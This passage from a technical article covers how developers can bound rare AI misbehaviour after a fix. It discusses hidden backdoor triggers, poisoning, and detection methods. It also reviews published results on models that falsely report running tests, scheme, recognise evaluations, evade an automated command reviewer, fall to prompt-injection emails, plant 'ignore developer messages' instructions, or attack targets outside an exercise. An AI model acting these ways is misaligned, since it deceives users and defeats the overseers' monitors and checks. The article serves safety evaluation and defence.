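If secure digital signatures exist, the company can put a backdoor in any classifier, and someone who can only submit inputs and read the answers could not feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored and original versions differ, however cleverly they choose the inputs. For certain simple kinds of network, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone who has the weights and the training data. This second result assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as some involving lattices, have no efficient solution. Cryptographers widely rely on assumptions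 of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

These theorems limit what we can claim about whether a backdoor exists, but they don't change the estimated failure rate. Inputs that trigger an undetectable backdoor must be vanishingly rare under the test distribution, since otherwise ordinary sampling would reveal them. The zero-failure bound therefore remains valid for that distribution, but someone who knows the trigger can still use it at will.

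The theorems also assume a trainer who intends to hide something, so a developer who trained the coding assistant from scratch has less reason to worry than one who started from weights a stranger posted online. The full-access result covers simple classifiers and doesn't show that a trigger in a large language model must be undetectable to someone who has the model's weights.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on poisoning, in which an attacker slips bad examples into the training data. If the trigger condition reaches the model only through the labels on those examples, training has to learn the condition from them. A defender with access to the weights and just as many labelled examples can repeat the process and recover the condition. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to install a condition that is too hard for such a defender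 to learn.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof. The attack and the reconstruction both worked when the secret condition was simple, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples that already contain the trigger. Kaneko notes that the result doesn't cover detecting a backdoor or finding a first triggering input, which the developer still hasn't done after a clean test.

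### Triggers need a cause

One objection to the indistinguishability argument is that most untested inputs are not plausible triggers. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ ten-token phrases, but a phrase can become a trigger only if something in training connects it to the misbehavior, and this happens for almost none of them. A developer who knows the training data can therefore give most imaginable triggers a negligible prior probability and concentrate on the few with a plausible cause.

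This is a good reason not to treat a clean result as worthless, but the reassurance comes from the prior, not the test. Suppose the developer starts with a 50% probability that the fix is complete, 48% that every session still carries a 1-in-1,000 risk, and 2% that the assistant has a trigger absent from the test distribution.

| Hypothesis | Before testing | After 3,000 clean sessions | After unlimited clean sessions |
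|---|---|---|---|
| Complete fix | 50% | 91.9% | 96.2% |
| Risk of 1 in 1,000 in every session | 48% | 4.4% | 0% |
| Trigger absent from the test | 2% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

The probability of a hidden trigger nearly doubles because clean sessions are evidence against the risk of 1 in 1,000. As that hypothesis becomes less probable, the other two become more probable, and their ratio stays at 25 to 1.

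The developer also has to justify the 2%. A trigger could easily remain after a corrective fix, because the misbehavior was already there and retraining may have removed it only in the kinds of session that the training data covered. The assistant may also have learned to recognize tests. If all the corrective training took place in the developer's sandbox, it may have learned to report honestly only there. These two possibilities deserve far more probability than a trigger that is a random ten-token phrase.

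### Wider inputs and directed search

Another reply is to test inputs that ordinary sampling would miss, for example by using the very wide distribution that the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* suggests (see the previous section). For the 2032 example, Hilton suggests randomizing what the developer can't predict, such as the president's name, so that at least some of the documents look convincing. The probability of sampling the trigger is then small instead of zero.

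That probability may be far too small to estimate by counting. If ten details all have to look right and each random choice succeeds one time in ten, only 1 document in 10 billion will convince the model, and a 95% chance of including one would require about 30 billion tests. Estimating such a small probability would require the internal methods from the previous section, which so far work only on tiny models. The distribution also has to include the trigger, and someone in Hilton's audience asked how a developer would come up with such a distribution.

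Developers can test for triggers they can imagine without loosening the bound for ordinary sessions much. If 300 of the 3,000 sessions carry future dates, unfamiliar output formats or other deliberate changes, and the 2,700 ordinary sessions are clean, the upper bound on the ordinary failure rate is still about 1 in 900. If the altered sessions are clean too, the upper bound on the failure rate under that particular set of changes is 1 in 100.

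Directed search goes further by using clues about where triggers are likely to be. The results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the training data is one source of clues. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two others. Backdoored models often reproduce fragments of the data that installed the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger itself, and they often react to partial or corrupted versions of the trigger. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an exhaustive search for a three-token trigger in such a model would cover 100,000 candidates instead of $10^{15}$.

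Microsoft's scanner uses these clues to rank likely triggers without knowing the backdoor. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, Microsoft found it effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and less well on open-ended behavior such as writing insecure code. Triggers for false claims about tests would probably be hard to find too, because the wording of the claims varies from session to session. The scanner also depends on memorized training data, which may be missing for a trigger left behind by an incomplete fix. A search that finds nothing is therefore evidence against the kinds of trigger the scanner can find, but it doesn't bound the rest.

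### Looking inside the model

The indistinguishability argument covers only behavior, so examining weights and activations might distinguish two models that pass the same tests. In the 2032 example, Hilton hopes that an analyst could find the branch in the model's computation and remove it. For example, three neurons might each respond to a different detail of the date, and the analyst might see that the model would misbehave if all three were active together. The analyst wouldn't need an input that activates them. No one has done this for a full-size model.

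Follow-up work on the *Sleeper Agents* models found that a simple classifier trained on activations could predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor would be active on a given input. Such a classifier could help a developer monitor real sessions, but before release it can detect the backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to detect triggers that a test run didn't sample. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on around 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then run both models on different prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ. The copy wasn't trained on the trigger, so it shouldn't reproduce the computation that the trigger sets off. Prompts related to the trigger may also rank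 highly and show the developer where to look.

| Hidden behavior | Score of prompts with the trigger | Score of near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204 | 3.7 |
| Writes a hostile phrase after a deployment marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The scores are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Near misses matter most, because the developer doesn't have the trigger. They scored well above ordinary prompts for the deployment marker but barely above them for the racist prompts. The researchers had chosen a few groups of the test prompts for being close to triggers, though they argue that any large collection would contain such prompts.

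To check a fix with this method, a developer needs a clean model for comparison. The pre-fix version would be a poor choice because it may react to the same trigger, which would hide the difference. An unrelated public model avoids that problem, but training must first remove all the ordinary differences between the two models.

A developer who finds an internal signal of a behavior may still be unable to remove the behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of tokens. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, while suppressing certain other features stopped it. All these experiments started with behavior the researchers already knew about. They can show that a method finds some triggers, but they don't measure how likely it is that the coding assistant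 has no trigger when the developer finds none.

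## Stating the result and checking it after release

A developer who has tested a fix may want to announce it in one sentence: "We fixed the false test reports, and the new version made none in 3,000 sessions." This may be true, but a reader can't tell from it how often the assistant still makes false claims. A sounder version takes a paragraph:

> Version 2 of the coding assistant falsely claims to have run tests in fewer than 1 in 450 sessions (one-sided 95% confidence). The judge flagged no false claims in 3,000 test sessions. The sessions are a random sample of September's production traffic from repositories that supplied no training data, and each ran once with production settings. The judge was not used in training and caught 40 of 50 known false claims. The bound allows for claims the judge may miss and for one earlier version that failed the same test. It assumes that sessions fail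 independently, that the judge catches the remaining false claims as often as the known ones, and that users keep sending similar sessions. The test did not cover business accounts or the test-runner format due in November. The assistant may have recognized some sessions as tests.

The bound is weaker than 1 in 1,000 because the developer has divided the 5% chance of error. Half covers the judge, whose sensitivity is then at least 66.3%, and the rest covers the two versions at 1.25% each:

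$$r \lesssim \frac{\ln(1/0.0125)}{3000 \times 0.663} \approx \frac{1}{450}.$$

If the old rate was 2%, this still means that the retraining cut it by a factor of at least nine.

| What to state | What can go wrong if the developer leaves it out |
|---|---|
| The failure and its judge | A narrower definition or a more lenient judge lowers the count without any change in the model |
| The target distribution | Readers apply a rate from ordinary sessions to difficult ones, or the reverse |
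| The number of independent runs | 3,000 rollouts could be 30 prompts run 100 times each, which guarantees a bound of only about 10% |
| The number of failures | One failure in 3,000 is 0.03%, which a table may print as 0.0% |
| The bound and its confidence level | Readers take 0% as the rate |
| The method and its assumptions | An extrapolated estimate looks as solid as a count |
| The fixes tried | The version that passed may be the luckiest of ten |
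| The conditions not covered | Readers assume that the test included them |

### What some published results support

In September 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of training against scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Reichherzer and colleagues, the trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no misgrading, one of the misbehaviors tested, in 2,800 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the upper bound on its misgrading rate is about 0.11%, or 1 in 935. If they had come from 28 scenarios run 100 times each, the guaranteed bound would rise to about 10%. Concluding that the training helped would also require the original o4-mini to misgrade at least five times in a test of the same size.

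OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test of whether models try to get around Auto-review, a feature of the company's Codex coding tool in which a second model blocks commands it considers unsafe. Each rollout starts just after a block, and the model fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a badly configured setup to bypass the reviewer. At maximum reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5% of rollouts, and Astra failed in none. OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had ended, so the training could not have targeted it.

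However, the text doesn't give the number of rollouts for this test or for two later reruns, so readers can only guess at an upper bound on the rate. Sol exploited the bad configuration in 0.3% of rollouts, so it must have had at least 286 rollouts for the share to round to that figure. If Astra had at least as many, and they were independent, its upper bound is about 1% or lower. That bound would apply to the rate *per blocked command*. If only 1 session in 100 contained a block, the rate per session would be about a hundred times lower.

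The definition of failure also changed between reports. In one rerun, which gave Astra simulated deadlines of four minutes to one year, OpenAI reports how often the model *completed* a prohibited action. That was again 0%, but this measure leaves out unsuccessful attempts, which the original test counted. (A judge flagged one attempt, and a manual review found that it was a false alarm.)

Other results in the card do come with counts, including several for dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. In one test, each dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks that tried to make it leak data or divert payments. None of the 16,600 attack emails in 100 rollouts succeeded. Counting emails gives an upper bound of about 1 in 5,500, while counting rollouts gives 3%. The 3% bound is safer because the emails in a rollout all went to the same running agent, so they are probably not independent.

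| Result | Failures | Upper bound if the runs are independent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini after anti-scheming training: misgrading | 0 of 2,800 | 0.11% |
| Astra: false data labels after a prompt explained the harm | 0 of 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Dots: attack emails, counted by rollout | 0 of 100 | 3.0% |
| Dots: misleading hints in notifications | 0 of 151 | 2.0% |
| Dots: the user's permission changes during a task | 0 of 17 | 16% |
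| Astra: getting around Auto-review | 0 of an unstated number | None |

Every row is a 0% result, but the bounds differ by a factor of about 1,000.

The tightest bound, 1 in 6,700, needs a qualification too. It comes from 20,000 runs by Apollo Research, which also found that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs without the explanation. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo therefore considers low failure rates weak evidence about the model's alignment. If Astra recognized half of the 20,000 runs as tests and always behaved well in those, the bound for the other half would be about 1 in 3,300.

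OpenAI made a similar point in a note it added six days after publishing the card: seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

### When the failures are common

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open-weight models. For all ten failures, models trained with the leading method did better than models without that training on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

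The study's main measure is the share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that a method closes. Where the score is simply the share $b$ of good responses, and the method closes a share $c$ of the gap, the remaining failure rate is

$$(1-b)(1-c).$$

If a model behaves well 60% of the time and a fix closes half the gap to 100%, the model still fails 20% of the time. In two runs of the complete system on sycophancy, the agents closed an average of 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap across benchmarks, so a lot of the measured sycophancy probably remained.

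The benchmarks have about 200 test examples on average and at least 25. Two hundred examples are enough to show the failure rate falling from 40% to 20%, but a perfect score on them would still leave an upper bound of 1.5% on that rate. With 25 examples, the bound would be 11%. Chen and colleagues chose benchmarks on which the original model scored below 90%, so the study concerns common failures. They list unknown and rare failures as an open problem because some have no benchmark for automated researchers to optimize.

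Some of their reporting is worth copying. When a benchmark generates many questions from each template, they count the scenarios, not the generated questions, toward the minimum of 25. They acknowledge that each winning score is biased upward because it is the best of roughly 150. They also excluded 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, including 26 in which the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

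They are just as careful about side effects. A method fails their general capability check only if its score falls by more than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points, so they describe the check as ruling out a collapse. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A developer who says that a fix "didn't break anything else" needs to state the smallest change the test could have detected.

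### Counting after release

After release, the developer can keep sampling real sessions and judging them. Williams and colleagues did this as the last step of their deployment simulations and found that one forecast was 21 times too low.

Clean sessions after release lower the bound just as they do before release. Suppose the developer reviews 1,000 randomly chosen sessions a day with a reliable judge. If all are clean, the total, including the original 3,000, reaches 30,000 after 27 days, and the bound falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Reaching 1 in 100,000 takes about 297 days.

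As long as no failure appears, the developer can update this bound every day without correcting for repeated checks. The bound drops below the true rate $r$ only if about $3/r$ sessions in a row pass without a failure, and the chance of that is 5% no matter how often the developer checks.

A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence than clean reviews. If users report only 1 in 1,000 false claims, a day with a million sessions and no complaints gives a bound of about 1 in 330, which is weaker than the bound from the original test. Matching the 3,000 reviewed sessions would take three such days.

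Unmonitored sessions don't count as clean either. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use in ChatGPT, Codex and its main programming interface, but not in an older interface called Chat Completions. For some other requests, the monitor checks each one separately and can't connect them into a complete session. It could easily miss a false claim about tests in those requests, because recognizing one requires access to the earlier commands.

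### What one incident changes

Suppose a second reviewer confirms a false claim in one of the 30,000 reviewed sessions. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. There is now also a lower bound of about 1 in 585,000, so the developer can no longer say that the fix removed the failure. The developer would need about 17,400 more sessions without a false claim to bring the upper bound back to 1 in 10,000. Even then, the chance of error is 7.6% instead of 5%, as it is for any test that a developer extends after one failure.

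If a customer reports the false claim instead, it doesn't belong in this count, because nobody picked that session at random. The report still shows that the failure isn't gone, and it gives the developer a session to replay and a reason to search for similar ones.

Public incident reports usually omit the total needed to calculate a rate. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes, among other cases, an unreleased model that inserted instructions to ignore developer messages into summaries of its own context. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries, but the article doesn't say how many summaries there were in total, so the rate could be 1 in 1,000 (if there were 27,000) or 1 in a million (if there were 27 million). A rise in reported incidents can also come from more use, closer monitoring or a greater willingness to report.

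OpenAI's new disclosure procedure should at least make reports more timely. It sets a deadline of six business days for cases ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases can take longer. Fried and Sabin don't mention a requirement to state how many uses the company searched. Including that number and the search method would often let readers estimate roughly how often the misbehavior occurs.

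### When to restart the count

The safest course is to restart the count after any retraining, even if its purpose had nothing to do with false claims.

A new system prompt can matter as much as new weights. In tests described in OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. That edit cut the rate by a factor of 30, and removing a similar line from the coding assistant's prompt could raise its rate by as much. Changes to tools, sampling settings or session length are also reasons to restart.

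A new judge is easier to deal with. If the developer has kept the transcripts, the new judge can grade the old sessions and the count can continue. If the mix of users changes, the developer can restart the count or loosen the bound to allow for the change.

Because some changes go unnoticed, it helps to report a bound for recent sessions alongside the one for all sessions. If the assistant's failure rate jumps to 1 in 2,000 after 300,000 clean reviews, the first new failure hardly changes the overall average, but a window of the latest 30,000 sessions would eventually contain about 15 failures. However, a window of this size can never give a bound below 1 in 10,000, even with no failures.

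### Choosing a method

| What the developer needs | Access and budget | Method | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed bound of $3/n$ on the overall rate | Any access; $n$ judged sessions | Direct counting | An upper bound at a stated confidence level |
| The failure rate on one input, around 1 in 10,000 or lower | The model's weights or token probabilities; usually hundreds or thousands of responses | Importance sampling | An estimate, which is too low if the proposal misses a form of failure |
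| The rates before and after a narrow fix, down to about 1 in 100,000 | Token probabilities from both versions; about 1,000 judged rollouts and many unjudged ones | Two-checkpoint estimation | An estimate, so far tested only on short code with fixed prompts |
| The risk of the worst input among many future ones | A way to measure the elicitation probability of each sampled input | Tail forecasting | A forecast, which fails if the sample lacks a risky kind of input |
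| A bound tighter than the budget allows | Prompts and answers only | Direct counting, plus a safeguard | The bound that the budget can buy, and a separate measurement of the safeguard |

Only direct counting gives an upper bound with a known chance of error. If a release rule requires such a bound, the other methods can't replace direct counting, but they can help the developer decide whether a large count is worth running.

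Suppose a test session costs 50 cents to run and judge. Showing that the misbehavior rate is below 1 in 10,000 costs about \$15,000, and the developer should probably just run the sessions and count the misbehaviors. Showing that it is below 1 in 100,000 costs about \$150,000. Before spending that, the developer could try two-checkpoint estimation on the final reports of a few sessions. If the estimates are around 1 in 5,000, the assistant will almost certainly fail the large test, and the money is better spent on another fix. If they are around 1 in a million, the assistant is more likely to pass, but the developer still has to run the large test to claim the bound.

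### When to add a safeguard instead

More testing measures the failure rate but doesn't lower it. A safeguard can reduce the number of failures that reach users, and its effect is often easier to demonstrate. For the coding assistant, a program could compare each final report with the command log and block any false claim that a test was run.

If the assistant's failure rate is at most $r$ and the safeguard stops at least a share $c$ of failures, users see a rate of at most

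$$r(1-c).$$

To state that users see fewer than 1 false claim in 10,000 sessions, the developer could show that $r$ is below 1 in 1,000 and $c$ is at least 90%. With a 2.5% chance of error for each, this takes 3,688 clean sessions and a safeguard that stops all of 36 known false claims. Direct counting would take 29,956 clean sessions. The shorter test is valid only if the 36 known false claims resemble the ones that remain. For example, a safeguard that only checks whether any test command ran would miss an assistant that runs one test file and reports on the whole suite.

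OpenAI tested Auto-review for dots in a similar way. It edited real sessions to create 30 disallowed actions in each of six categories, then measured how many the reviewer blocked. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer refused ordinary work. Blocking all 30 actions in a category would show only that the reviewer stops at least about 90% of such actions. The reviewer did somewhat worse when the user's permission was ambiguous.

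A safeguard is the better investment when the tolerable rate is far below anything the developer can afford to test, or when a plausible trigger lies outside the test distribution. It is also better when even a few failures are unacceptable, because monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened. If reviewers read a share $\phi$ of all sessions, the number of failures that must occur before there is a 95% chance of catching one is about

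$$\frac{3}{\phi}.$$

With 1,000 reviews among a million daily sessions, that is about 3,000 false claims. This number doesn't depend on the failure rate, because a higher rate only means that users encounter that many sooner.

A safeguard against irreversible harm has to act before the harm occurs. OpenAI's live monitor for Astra runs alongside the model and can pause a conversation, but the company warns that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. A developer might worry that the coding assistant will delete a production database and conceal it. Showing by counting that this is rare enough to tolerate would take about thirty years of clean sessions at full traffic, much longer than denying the assistant permission to delete production data.
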